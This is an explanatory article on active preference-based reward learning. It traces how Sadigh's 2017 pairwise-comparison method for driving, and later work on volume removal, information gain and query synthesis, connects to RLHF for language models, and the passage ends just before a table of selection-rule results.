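# Active preference-based reward learning from pairwise trajectory comparisons

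## Learning a reward from choices between two trajectories

Active preference-based reward learning is a way to learn what a person wants from a robot. A program shows the person two possible behaviours, the person picks the better one, and the program updates its estimate of the person's preferences. The method is called "active" because the program selects each new pair so that the answer will be as informative as possible. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) sets out an influential version of the method and tests it on driving. Sadigh's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), gives the mathematics at greater length.

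The method addresses a problem that designers of self-driving cars and robot arms face. Planning software needs a reward function, a rule that gives each possible behaviour a number, higher for better behaviour, so that it can search for the behaviour with the highest number. Most people would agree that the rule for a car should favour staying on the road, keeping clear of other cars and making progress. They would agree much less on the trade-offs, such as how much delay an extra metre of clearance is worth. Someone has to put figures on these trade-offs, and passengers differ on what the figures should be.

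### Why ask for comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning is the older way to avoid writing a reward function by hand. A person demonstrates the task, and an algorithm looks for a reward function under which the demonstration would score well. This works only if people can demonstrate what they want.

People often can't demonstrate a task well with a robot arm. In *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching*, Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues (2012) asked 34 students with no robotics experience to teach a humanoid robot by taking hold of its seven-jointed arm and moving it. The tasks were easy, such as stacking a block or closing the lid of a box, and the students could practise first. When the robot reproduced what it had learned from continuous demonstrations, 16 students had taught the task successfully, nine partly and nine not at all. The learning algorithm may have caused some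 of those failures. Sadigh's claim that people cannot coordinate seven degrees of freedom at a time is stronger than this result, which shows that many novices do it badly. In *Novel Interaction Strategies for Learning from Teleoperation*, Akgun, Subramanian and Thomaz compared remote control with moving the arm by hand and found remote control uncomfortable to use.

Most adults can drive, but their demonstrations show how they drive, which may not be how they want to be driven. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) recorded 15 students driving a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. At a later session the students rode as passengers and rated four driving styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's and their own. The researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that nobody would recognise their own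 driving. On average the students preferred a style more defensive than their own. On each task at least 80% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but between 46% and 67% failed to identify which style was closest.

The study was small, and the gap between people's own driving style and the style they preferred was statistically significant on only two of the four tasks. The gap also doesn't seem to hold for everyone. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* describes work by Nojoumian and Craig in which people who trusted self-driving cars wanted one that matched their own driving. Still, a designer who copies a passenger's driving is assuming that this passenger wants the same.

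Sadigh points out that a demonstration covers only the situations a driver happens to meet, and ordinary driving data will hardly ever contain a forced choice between two bad outcomes. A program can construct such a situation and have a person choose between the outcomes.

People find it hard to use a numerical scale, such as one to ten, consistently. Some give high scores, some give low ones, and the same person's scoring drifts over time. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested scoring against comparison in seven online experiments with 100 people each. Half the task versions asked for a number, such as the distance between two cities, and half asked only which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons and counted the errors. For city distances, direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the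 time and converted scores 46% of the time. Comparisons had a lower error rate and took less time in all seven experiments. However, the two tasks closest to matters of taste, rating advertising taglines and rating search results, had no correct answers, so "error" there meant disagreement between people. The advantage of comparisons in these tasks was small, with 29% error against 31% for taglines and 22% against 27% for search results.

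Each answer to a comparison carries at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration shows a person's action at every moment. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, calls this an important limitation of learning from comparisons and proposes choosing the questions carefully to address it. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, address it by using both demonstrations and comparisons.

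### Describing a drive with five numbers

A person compares trajectories, which are finite sequences of states and actions. Here, each trajectory is a few moments of a car's motion among other cars. In Sadigh's simulator, a car's state is its position, heading and speed, and the actions are steering and acceleration. Simple equations of motion link one state to the next. The car moves in the direction it faces, turns faster when it drives faster, and loses speed to friction.

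Both trajectories in a query share a scenario, meaning the same starting state and the same actions by the other car. Otherwise, someone might prefer a trajectory merely because the traffic in it was lighter.

To get from a trajectory to a reward, the program first measures some properties of it, which researchers call features. The 2017 work used five:

- Road edge: c₁·exp(−c₂·r²), where r is the distance to the edge and c₁ and c₂ are scaling constants. The value is large near the edge and fades quickly as the car moves away.
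- Lane: a function of the same shape, for the distance to the middle of the lane.
- Speed: (v − v_max)², the squared gap between the car's speed and the speed limit.
- Heading: how closely the car points along the road.
- Distance from the other car: a bell-shaped bump around that car, stretched along its direction of travel, so that a gap of a few metres in front of it counts as closer than the same gap beside it.

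Adding up each feature over all the time steps of trajectory A gives a list of five totals, Φ(A). A second list of five numbers, the weights w, records how much the person cares about each total and in which direction. The reward is the sum of the products:

w·Φ(A) = w₁Φ₁(A) + w₂Φ₂(A) + … + w₅Φ₅(A)

The road-edge feature is large when the car is close to the edge, so a person who wants the car to stay on the road has a negative weight on that feature. Everything the program has to learn about a person is in the weights w. The designer chooses the features, so a passenger who cares about something outside the list, such as smooth braking, cannot express that preference through this formula.

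### From an answer to a belief

If people always chose the trajectory with the higher reward, each answer would settle something for certain. People make mistakes, though, and they hesitate when two options are nearly equal. Sadigh therefore assumes that the person chooses A with probability

exp(w·Φ(A)) / [exp(w·Φ(A)) + exp(w·Φ(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·d))

where d = Φ(A) − Φ(B) is the feature difference between the two trajectories. Dividing the top and bottom of the left side by exp(w·Φ(A)) gives the right side. When the two rewards are equal, the choice is a coin toss. A reward gap of 2 makes the better trajectory the choice 88% of the time, and a gap of 5 makes it the choice more than 99% of the time. Statisticians know this formula as the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, one of the two models of comparison that Shah and colleagues analyse in most detail. The formula also means that d is the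 only thing about a query that matters. Two quite different pairs of trajectories with the same feature difference would teach the program exactly the same thing.

The program maintains a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible weights. At the start, every w in the unit ball (all lists of weights with length at most 1) is equally likely. Sadigh justifies the limit on length by noting that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes which trajectory is better. But length does affect the choice formula, because a longer w makes the reward gaps larger and the answers more consistent.

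After each answer, the program updates its belief about w using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each w by the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

Suppose, for example, that there are only two features, speed and distance from the other car, and only four possible sets of weights, each with a 25% chance: the person likes speed (1,0), likes distance (0,1), dislikes speed (−1,0) or dislikes distance (0,−1). In the query, trajectory A is two units faster than B and keeps two units more distance, so d = (2,2). The person picks A.

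| Weights | w·d | Chance of picking A | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 2 | 88% | 25% | 44% |
| (0,1) | 2 | 88% | 25% | 44% |
| (−1,0) | −2 | 12% | 25% | 6% |
| (0,−1) | −2 | 12% | 25% | 6% |

For the first row, 0.25 × 0.88 = 0.22. The four products add up to 0.5, so the row's new probability is 0.22 / 0.5 = 0.44. The answer makes it improbable that the person dislikes speed or distance, but it doesn't show which of the two they like, because A was faster and also kept more distance. Finding that out would take a query in which one trajectory is faster and the other keeps more distance.

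A stricter rule would have eliminated the last two rows instead of leaving them at 6% each. Suppose the program repeats the question and the person, who misclicked the first time, picks B. The strict rule would then eliminate the first two rows as well, leaving no possible weights. Under Bayes' rule, the two answers cancel and the belief returns to 25% for each row. Later answers can therefore correct a mistake, though the program has to ask more questions.

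### Storing the belief as samples

A table can list a probability for each of four candidates, but a five-dimensional ball contains too many possible weights to list. Even a coarse grid with 100 values for each weight would have ten billion points. Sadigh instead stores the belief as a set of sampled weight vectors, with more samples from more probable regions. The program then computes any quantity it needs, such as the average weights or the chance that the person will pick A, by averaging over the samples.

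A random walk called the Metropolis algorithm produces the samples of w. At each step, the computer proposes a w′ near the current w and compares their probabilities. If w′ is more probable, the walk moves there. If w′ is a third as probable, the walk moves there with probability one third and otherwise stays put. Over many steps, the walk visits each region in proportion to its probability. The algorithm uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, so the computer can skip the rescaling step in Bayes' rule, which would require an integral over the whole ball.

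The belief over the weights has a single peak, so the random walk avoids a problem it can have with several separate peaks, where it may stay near one and miss the others. The peak is single because the belief is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm, plotted over the weights, never curves upward. Taking the logarithm turns the product of all the answers into a sum. Each answer adds a term that never curves upward, and the uniform starting belief adds a flat one, so the sum never curves upward either. This holds however many answers come in, even if they contradict one another. Sadigh points to existing algorithms that sample efficiently from log-concave distributions.

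In practice Sadigh replaced the choice formula with a cruder one, min(1, exp(I·w·d)), where I is +1 if the person picked A and −1 if the person picked B. Weights that agree with the answer keep all their probability, and weights that disagree lose more of it the more strongly they disagree. This version is also log-concave, and its peak is always at w = 0, so the walk can start there without a new search after every answer. In the four-row example both formulas give the same percentages. In general, though, the cruder one does not distinguish weights that barely agree with an answer from weights that agree strongly. Because zero weights express no preference, the peak is useless as an estimate of the person's preferences, so the estimate is the average of the samples instead.

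### Earlier work on learning from comparisons

Most of these ingredients existed before 2017. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, recast inverse reinforcement learning as a Bayesian problem of inferring preferences, though from observed behaviour. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had in mind robot swarms, where an expert can neither write a reward function nor demonstrate what one robot should do, but can say which of two results looks better. Their algorithm used a weighted sum of trajectory features, as Sadigh's does. It compared each new behaviour with the best one so far, and chose the new behaviour taking into account how useful the comparison would be. On two simulated test problems, about two dozen rankings were enough to learn competent behaviour.

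The closest forerunner is probably *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. They used pairs of short trajectories from a common starting state, allowed for noisy answers, and represented their belief with random samples. But their belief was over policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state, and their model scored a trajectory by how closely it resembled what the person's ideal policy would do. To find a query, their program drew random starting states and ran pairs of sampled policies from them. A more selective version then picked the most promising of the resulting pairs.

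Sadigh and colleagues present their continuous queries as the novel part. Wilson and colleagues' trajectories also obeyed their simulators' laws of motion, because simulated policies had produced them. The larger step was to build the query from scratch instead of drawing candidates. The starting state, the other car's actions and the two sequences of steering and acceleration are all continuous, so an optimiser can adjust them directly, within the car's physical limits. It adjusts them towards the pair whose answer should remove the most probability from the belief, a criterion known as volume removal.

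## How the system decides which two trajectories to show

The program has to choose a query before it knows how the person will answer. In volume removal, it therefore calculates how each of the two possible answers would change the belief. After the program updates the probabilities for an answer, but before it rescales them, they add up to less than one. The shortfall is the volume that the answer removes. Sadigh scores each query by the smaller of its two volumes, which is the least that the person's answer can remove, and looks for the query with the highest score.

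Under the logistic choice formula, 1/(1 + exp(−w·d)), the person picks A with probability P(A) and B with probability P(B), averaged over the program's belief. The answer A keeps a share P(A) of the total and removes the remaining P(B), and the answer B removes P(A). The score is therefore the smaller of P(A) and P(B). Its maximum is 0.5, which it reaches when both answers are equally likely under the program's belief.

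The example with four sets of weights shows why looking for this often makes sense. After the person's first answer, liking speed and liking distance were equally likely, at 44% each. Asking the same question again would score only 0.21, because the program already assigns answer A a 79% probability. The query with d = (2,−2), which would distinguish these two preferences, scores 0.5.

### Building a pair from scratch

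The program chooses a query by searching over the starting state and the controls of both cars. It cannot choose the feature difference directly, because a feasible pair of trajectories has to produce that difference.

A chain of formulas connects these ingredients to the score. The equations of motion turn the starting state and controls into two trajectories, and the features turn the trajectories into d. The choice formula then turns d and each sampled set of weights into a probability of picking A, and the average over the samples is P(A). Because the program can differentiate each formula, it can compute a gradient, which shows how a small change in any ingredient, such as steering slightly further left at the third time step, would affect the score. In this method, called query synthesis, the program adjusts all the ingredients in the direction that raises the score and repeats until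 no small change raises it further. Sadigh uses the average over samples because it has a gradient, although efficient algorithms exist for computing the removed volume itself.

The search can stop at a local optimum, a query that scores higher than its close neighbours but lower than some quite different query.

### Tests with a simulated driver

Sadigh tested the method with an ideal simulated user, who answered each query by comparing the two trajectories' rewards under a hidden set of weights. After every answer, Sadigh measured the alignment between the belief and the hidden weights, defined as the cosine of the angle between weights sampled from the belief and the true weights, averaged over the samples. Alignment starts at 0 because the initial belief favors no direction, and it reaches 1 when every sample points in the same direction as the true weights. Alignment does not depend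 on the length of the weight vector, so it measures how well the program has learned the trade-offs but not whether it has learned how consistently the person answers.

Sadigh compared the method with two simpler versions. The non-active version drew a scenario at random, drew two sets of weights from the current belief, and computed the best trajectory for each. This baseline is much harder to beat than showing two random trajectories, because the person compares trajectories that are each optimal for a plausible set of weights. The non-synthesis version chose its queries actively, but from a sampled set of ready-made ones.

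The full method did better than both the non-active version (t(1999) = 122.4) and the non-synthesis version (t(1999) = 35.4). Because t-values grow with the number of measurements, here 2,000 pairs, these show that the advantage was reliable, not that it was large. Dividing each by the square root of 2,000 gives a better measure of size. The average advantage was about 2.7 times the standard deviation of the paired differences over the non-active version, and about 0.8 times over the non-synthesis version. Choosing questions actively seems to have mattered more than building them from scratch.

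Another of Sadigh's results helps explain when synthesis is useful. All the algorithms did better when they could work with feature differences alone and did not have to produce real trajectories. Active choice still helped, but synthesis no longer had any advantage over a ready-made set. A feature difference here is only five numbers, so a sampled set can cover the space fairly well, and a search through a list can't get stuck at a local optimum. Synthesis is therefore a way to handle the much larger space of starting states and controls, and its value depends on how hard that space is to cover.

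### What the guarantee covers

The program greedily picks the best next query without planning the ones after it. Planning a whole sequence, with each question depending on the answers so far, is computationally intractable in general. Sadigh proves that if the best possible strategy removes a certain volume in k queries, the greedy program removes at least 1 − ε of that volume in k·ln(1/ε) queries. With ε = 0.05, ln(1/ε) is about 3, so 30 greedy queries remove at least 95% of what the best strategy removes in 10. The proof uses diminishing returns, meaning that a query is expected to remove no more volume later in the sequence than it would have removed earlier.

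The theorem assumes that people answer according to the logistic formula and that the program updates its belief with the same formula, although in practice Sadigh used a cruder one. It also ignores the errors that arise because the samples only approximate the belief and the search may miss the best query. Even the best query may remove very little, since the available trajectories limit which feature differences are possible. Sadigh and colleagues present the result as a bound on the number of iterations needed to converge, but the dissertation states that one cannot make strict claims about convergence in general.

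### Why two identical trajectories get the top score

Volume removal has a deeper problem, which Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019): a pair of identical trajectories is a global optimum. If A and B are the same, a person with any weights picks each with probability one half, so the predicted answer is 50/50 and the score is 0.5, the maximum.

The person's answer to such a query carries no information. In the four-row example, it would cut each row from 25% to 12.5%, and rescaling would bring each one back to 25%. The answer would remove half the volume but leave the belief unchanged. Ten of these queries in a row would remove 99.9% of the original volume without teaching the program anything. The greedy guarantee therefore puts no limit on the error in the learned weights. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse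 Sources of Human Feedback* that the guarantee concerns the belief before rescaling, so we can't infer much about learning from it.

Yet volume removal had worked in practice. Bıyık and colleagues credit this to the imperfect search, which tends to stop at local optima that are more informative than the global one. If so, a better optimiser could make the method worse.

Nearly identical pairs are also a problem, because a person who can't see the difference will answer more or less at random. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the right one. Volume removal can lead the robot to offer 4.9 and 5.1, which split the range in half.

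### Subtracting the person's own uncertainty

Bıyık and colleagues propose choosing the query with the highest information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the weights. An equivalent way to calculate it is to take the program's uncertainty about the answer and subtract the person's own:

information gain = h(average of p_w) − average of h(p_w)

Here p_w is the chance that a person with weights w picks A, and both averages are taken over the belief. The function h(p) = −p·log₂p − (1−p)·log₂(1−p) measures the uncertainty of a two-way choice in bits, from 0 when the outcome is certain to 1 when both options are equally likely. The person can answer a good query with confidence, but the program can't predict the answer.

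The four sets of weights, at 25% each, show how the two rules differ. The table lists three possible queries: two identical trajectories, a pair that differs only in speed, and the original pair, which differs in both speed and distance.

| Feature difference | Chance of picking A for weights (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0), (0,−1) | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |
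| (2,0) | 88%, 50%, 12%, 50% | 0.5 | 0.24 bits |
| (2,2) | 88%, 88%, 12%, 12% | 0.5 | 0.47 bits |

The program's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit in every row, so volume removal gives every query the same score. The person's uncertainty varies by query. With d = (2,2), everyone has a clear favourite and picks it 88% of the time, which leaves 0.53 bits of uncertainty and an information gain of 0.47 bits. With d = (2,0), the people who care only about distance have no reason to prefer either trajectory, so they choose at random, which raises the average uncertainty to 0.76 bits.

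Volume removal has this flaw with the logistic formula, but not with every formula. The 2017 algorithm updated its belief with a cruder formula, min(1, exp(±w·d)), where the sign depends on the answer. If the program also scored queries with that formula, the three rows would get 0, 0.22 and 0.43, the same order as information gain. Two identical trajectories would come last, because min(1, exp(0)) = 1 and neither answer would remove anything. The proof by Bıyık and colleagues requires the probabilities of the two answers to add up to one, as they do under the logistic formula. Under the cruder formula they add up to more than one, and to two for identical trajectories. So the flaw does not necessarily affect the 2017 driving results, but it does affect the greedy guarantee, which assumes the logistic formula.

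Information gain has no comparable guarantee. Bıyık and colleagues claimed one in 2019 but withdrew it in their 2020 article. The proof required information gain to have diminishing returns when each question depends on the previous answers, but it has them only when the list of questions is fixed in advance.

### Comparing the two rules

The 2019 simulations used four tasks: an abstract system with simple linear dynamics, the driving task, a robot tossing an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot (a single arm on a mobile base) reaching past obstacles. For each task, Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 people whose answers followed the logistic formula and so included mistakes. Information gain led to faster learning in all four tasks.

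Information gain also led to fewer wrong answers, meaning choices of the trajectory with the lower reward. Simulated people gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers with information gain, depending on the task, and 5.1 to 6.0 with volume removal. The gap was widest in the early questions. But information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did, so much of the difference comes from the unusually hard questions that volume removal selects.

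To save time, the program chose from 500,000 ready-made pairs of trajectories. Searching a list can't stop at the local optima that are supposed to help volume removal, so the comparison might have been unfair to it. Bıyık and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on three of the tasks with a continuous search, and information gain still performed better. They also tried letting people answer "about equal". This reduced wrong answers under both rules and stopped identical trajectories from being the best query for volume removal, but information gain again performed better.

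Simulated people who follow the formula exactly are an easy test for a rule built on that formula. Bıyık and colleagues also recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 queries from each rule in a random order, without knowing which rule produced which query, and rated how easy each choice was on a seven-point scale. People found the information-gain queries easier in all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they also reported less often that they couldn't tell the two options apart.

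At the end of those two tasks, each person saw one trajectory optimised for the weights learned with information gain and another for the weights learned with volume removal. On average, people preferred the information gain trajectory, and the difference was statistically significant in both tasks. This is probably the most useful result, because it concerns the robot's final behaviour rather than how easy the questions were to answer. The groups were small, though, and there was no such comparison for the Fetch robot.

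All of this depends on the choice model, which is the program's only way of predicting which questions a person will find easy. Under the logistic formula, a choice gets easier as the gap in reward grows. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) assume that people also answer unreliably when two options have too little in common to compare. Under their model, the best pair is a moderate distance apart.

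### When to stop and where to ask

Information gain also gives a stopping rule. The designer sets a threshold in bits for each query, for instance based on how long it takes to answer, and the program stops once no query's expected gain exceeds its threshold. Volume removal has no such natural stopping point, because under the logistic formula two identical trajectories score 0.5 however much the program has learned. Bıyık and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal, but the proof compares stopping with a list of further queries fixed in advance. A query that falls below its threshold could still be worth asking if the answer helps the program choose the next one.

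Information gain is still regularly used. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from a person's demonstrations, identifies the features that those demonstrations conveyed poorly, and makes the belief flat along them, so queries about those features have the highest information gain.

Synthesis still faces the problem of local optima that Sadigh described. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) draws many sets of weights from the belief instead of adjusting the controls directly. It keeps a few sets that differ strongly from one another, computes the best trajectory for each, and calculates the information gain of every pair. Sadigh's non-active baseline similarly compared the best trajectories for two sampled sets of weights, but *CRED* actively chooses among the pairs. An outer search also varies the surroundings, such as the positions of objects on a table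 or the surfaces of streets, to find a setting in which the trajectories differ most usefully.

Tung and colleagues tested this with 25 people, who answered six queries per task for each method. The researchers told participants which preferences to act on, so the true rewards were known. In a street-navigation task, the median correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.78, compared with 0.57 for a method that chose among ready-made random trajectories in randomly varied surroundings. In a tabletop task, the medians were 0.97 and 0.75, but that difference was not statistically significant. The method is computationally demanding because every setting that the outer search tries requires a new set of optimised trajectories.

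## From driving preferences to reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of learning from comparisons, because developers use it to train language models. It replaces Sadigh's weighted sum of features with a neural network called the reward model. A second network then learns to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly.

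### How RLHF works

For language models, developers usually start by training a model to imitate answers that people have written. The model then produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developers fit a reward model to many such choices, and it gives every answer a score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train the language model to produce answers with high scores. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the standard pipeline.

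If the person picked A, the reward model's error on that comparison is

−log σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If r(A) is 2 higher than r(B), the model assigns a probability of σ(2) = 0.88 to the person picking A. The error is −log σ(2) = 0.13 if the person picks A and −log σ(−2) = 2.13 if the person picks B. Training adjusts the network to lower the total error over all comparisons. For each comparison, the error changes with the reward gap at a rate whose size equals the probability that the model assigned to the other answer, which is 0.12 if the person picks A and 0.88 if the person picks B. An answer to which the model already assigned a high probability therefore changes the network little.

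In the last stage, the language model writes answers and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective as the average of r(answer) − λ·KL. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty keeps the language model close to the kinds of answers that people compared, where the reward model is most reliable.

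The error formula contains the same choice model as the driving method. If r(A) is the weighted sum w·Φ(A), then r(A) − r(B) = w·d, and σ(w·d) is the probability in Sadigh's model that the person picks A.

Sadigh's method keeps a belief over all the possible weights, while RLHF normally keeps only the weights that fit best. An answer's error is minus the logarithm of its probability, so under the logistic formula Sadigh's belief in any w is proportional to exp(−total error) and peaks at the weights with the lowest error. In the example with four sets of weights, liking speed and liking distance had the same error, 0.13, after the person's first answer. A program that only minimises error would settle on one of them, with no record that the other fits equally well and no basis for choosing the question that would separate them.

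### Two papers from the summer of 2017

According to *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), OpenAI's InstructGPT made RLHF popular in 2022, but the idea goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017). They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. A policy network acted in the simulator while people compared clips one or two seconds long and a reward model learned from their answers. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward. Nobody had written a reward function for backflips, but a one-legged robot learned to do them from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

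| | Driving method | RLHF as Christiano and colleagues built it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Weighted sum of five given features | Neural network that learns its own features |
| What the program keeps | A belief over all possible weights | One estimate, the average of three networks |
| Source of the pairs | Optimisation builds them from scratch | The program picks them from clips of recent behaviour |
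| Starting state | The same for both trajectories | Usually different |
| Comparisons | 15 per person and selection rule in the 2019 driving study | 700 for robots, 5,500 for Atari games |
| How the reward shapes behaviour | A planner searches for the best trajectory | A policy network learns by trial and error |

Much of the difference in the number of comparisons probably comes from the features supplied to the driving program. It already measured speed and lane position and had only five numbers to learn, whereas the Atari system had to learn from the screen what to measure. The larger number of comparisons was practical because the clips were short, and people took three to five seconds on average to answer.

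Christiano and colleagues also changed the choice model to assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so the predicted probability of picking the better clip never rises above 95%, however large the reward gap.

Despite these similarities, the driving paper was probably not a forerunner of RLHF. Christiano and colleagues posted their paper in June 2017 and Sadigh and colleagues presented theirs in July, likely too close together for either to have grown out of the other. Christiano and colleagues do not cite the driving paper.

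The two papers draw on some of the same earlier work. Christiano and colleagues state that their algorithm takes the same basic approach as Akrour's and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson's. Akrour's and Wilson's methods are also two of the closest forerunners of the driving method. Christiano and colleagues add that their work could count as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward. Dragan, who co-wrote the driving paper, had helped to develop that framework in 2016. One reviewer, whose report NeurIPS published, hesitated to accept the RLHF paper because its method was too similar to earlier preference-based reinforcement learning. The RLHF paper's main advance was scale. The driving paper influenced RLHF later, through research on which questions to ask.

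### Choosing questions by disagreement

Christiano and colleagues chose their questions actively, using a simpler rule than volume removal. They trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons. The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, and each model predicted which clip the person would choose in each pair. The program then showed the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most, because the earlier answers had not settled those choices.

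Disagreement avoids the flaw that volume removal has with identical trajectories. All the models give each trajectory in such a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, so their predictions have no variance. With the four sets of weights from the earlier example as the ensemble, the variance would be 0 for identical trajectories, 0.07 for the pair that differs only in speed and 0.15 for the pair that differs in both speed and distance. Information gain ranks the three pairs in the same order.

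Christiano and colleagues compared selecting questions by disagreement with selecting them at random, using simulated answers, and found that the disagreement rule made performance worse on some tasks. They called the rule a crude approximation and suggested choosing questions by the expected value of the information instead. The rule may have performed poorly partly because three networks are a small sample of all the rewards that could fit the answers.

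The reward model performed poorly when the program gathered all its comparisons at the start of training, because the policy soon reached situations that nobody had judged. Christiano and colleagues also doubted that much more money could be saved. They estimated that about 5,000 Atari comparisons took five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing cost about $25.

### Keeping a belief over a neural network

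A better measure of uncertainty would need something closer to Sadigh's belief, which is hard to maintain for a network. Even a Gaussian belief requires a covariance matrix, which records how the uncertainty in each parameter relates to the uncertainty in every other. For a million parameters, that matrix has a trillion entries. The belief is also no longer guaranteed to have a single peak, because that guarantee depended on the reward being a weighted sum. Instead of a network, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that comes with its own measure of uncertainty.

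Zhou and Bıyık (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep the network but let it vary in only 200 directions. They first train it on a small set of comparisons, record how its parameters move, and extract the main directions of that movement. Every candidate network then has the parameters

θ = θ* + A·z

where θ* is the end point of the initial training, z is a list of 200 numbers, and the matrix A converts z into changes to all the parameters. The covariance of z has only 40,000 entries. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, updates the belief about z in one calculation without going back to earlier answers. To choose a question, the program samples 100 values of z, turns each into a full network, and computes the information gain from their predictions.

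Zhou and Bıyık tested the method on 12 tasks from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded trajectories that includes walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. Each run used 60 queries, which simulated people answered according to the logistic formula. Averaged over the tasks, the method predicted unseen answers at least as well as four methods that represent uncertainty in other ways. It trained about five times as fast as one of these, an ensemble of five networks, and more than 40 times as fast as another, which uses random-walk sampling like Sadigh's but only on the network's last layer. Zhou and Bıyık also compared choosing queries by information gain, by disagreement, and by plain uncertainty about the answer. Active selection matched or beat random selection for all five methods only when it used information gain.

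The networks in the main tests had two hidden layers of 64 units, or a few thousand parameters, and Zhou and Bıyık say it is unclear whether the approach will work for the largest reward models. Better predictions also did not clearly lead to better behaviour. Policies trained on the rewards from each of the five methods performed about equally well, on par with or slightly below policies trained on the true reward. None of the methods predicted the answers well when they came from a crowd of real people with differing preferences.

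In the driving method, a person has to wait after every answer while the program runs a new random walk and a new search to choose the next question. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, shortened the wait by choosing ten questions at a time. The ten highest-scoring questions tend to be near copies of one another, so one of their methods starts with the top 200, finds the two most similar, discards the lower-scoring one, and repeats until ten remain. The program can't use the answers to some questions in a batch to choose the others, so it needs more questions in total. But several people can answer a batch at once, which suits RLHF projects with many annotators.

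### Does active selection help language models?

Recent results with language models are mixed on whether active selection is better than random selection. The most favourable result comes from Google DeepMind, where Asghari, Chute and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter language model (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026). The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the program chose the pair on which an ensemble of 100 small networks, all attached to one large reward model, disagreed most about which answer would be preferred. This is essentially the 2017 disagreement rule with a much larger ensemble, which added well under 5% to the number of parameters. When a prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment, the rule chose the pair "positive" and "Neutral" over the pair "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which mean the same thing.

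With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this system matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Choosing the pairs actively explains only part of that gain. The system also updated the language model after every 64 comparisons, whereas ordinary RLHF collected all its comparisons from the starting model. A version that updated continuously but compared random pairs also beat ordinary RLHF. Active selection improved on that version, but Asghari and colleagues give no separate figure for the improvement. Their forecast of a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons extends a fitted curve far beyond the data.

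*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection. The study used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and treats the change in an answer's log-probability during training as its reward. The active method picked the prompts on which the language model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. The study tested this method on four models with up to seven billion parameters and measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

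Random selection won more often than active selection for all three models when GPT-5-mini was the judge on harmlessness prompts (86% against 79%, 85% against 66%, and 69% against 65%). Results with other judges were mixed, and Oh and colleagues found no consistent advantage for active selection, which took 20 times as long per round. But some runs of a two-billion-parameter model trained with random selection collapsed, to the point of giving empty answers, and the runs with active selection largely avoided this.

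The two active methods measured different things. Asghari and colleagues estimated the reward model's uncertainty about people's choices. Oh and colleagues looked for unpredictable answers, which show only that the language model has many ways to respond. The model may still predict accurately which of those responses people prefer. A large predicted difference in reward also means that the program already predicts the result of the comparison with confidence, so the comparison should add little information about preferences.

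Yet Melikidze and colleagues found that pairs with large differences can be the best for training a language model. They collected answers from 30 models and compared several selection rules on the same prompts. One rule chose the pairs with the most uncertain outcome, and another paired an answer likely to be very good with one likely to be very bad. The table shows how much each rule raised the scores of a language model trained directly on the comparisons with DPO, and of a separate reward model trained on the same data.

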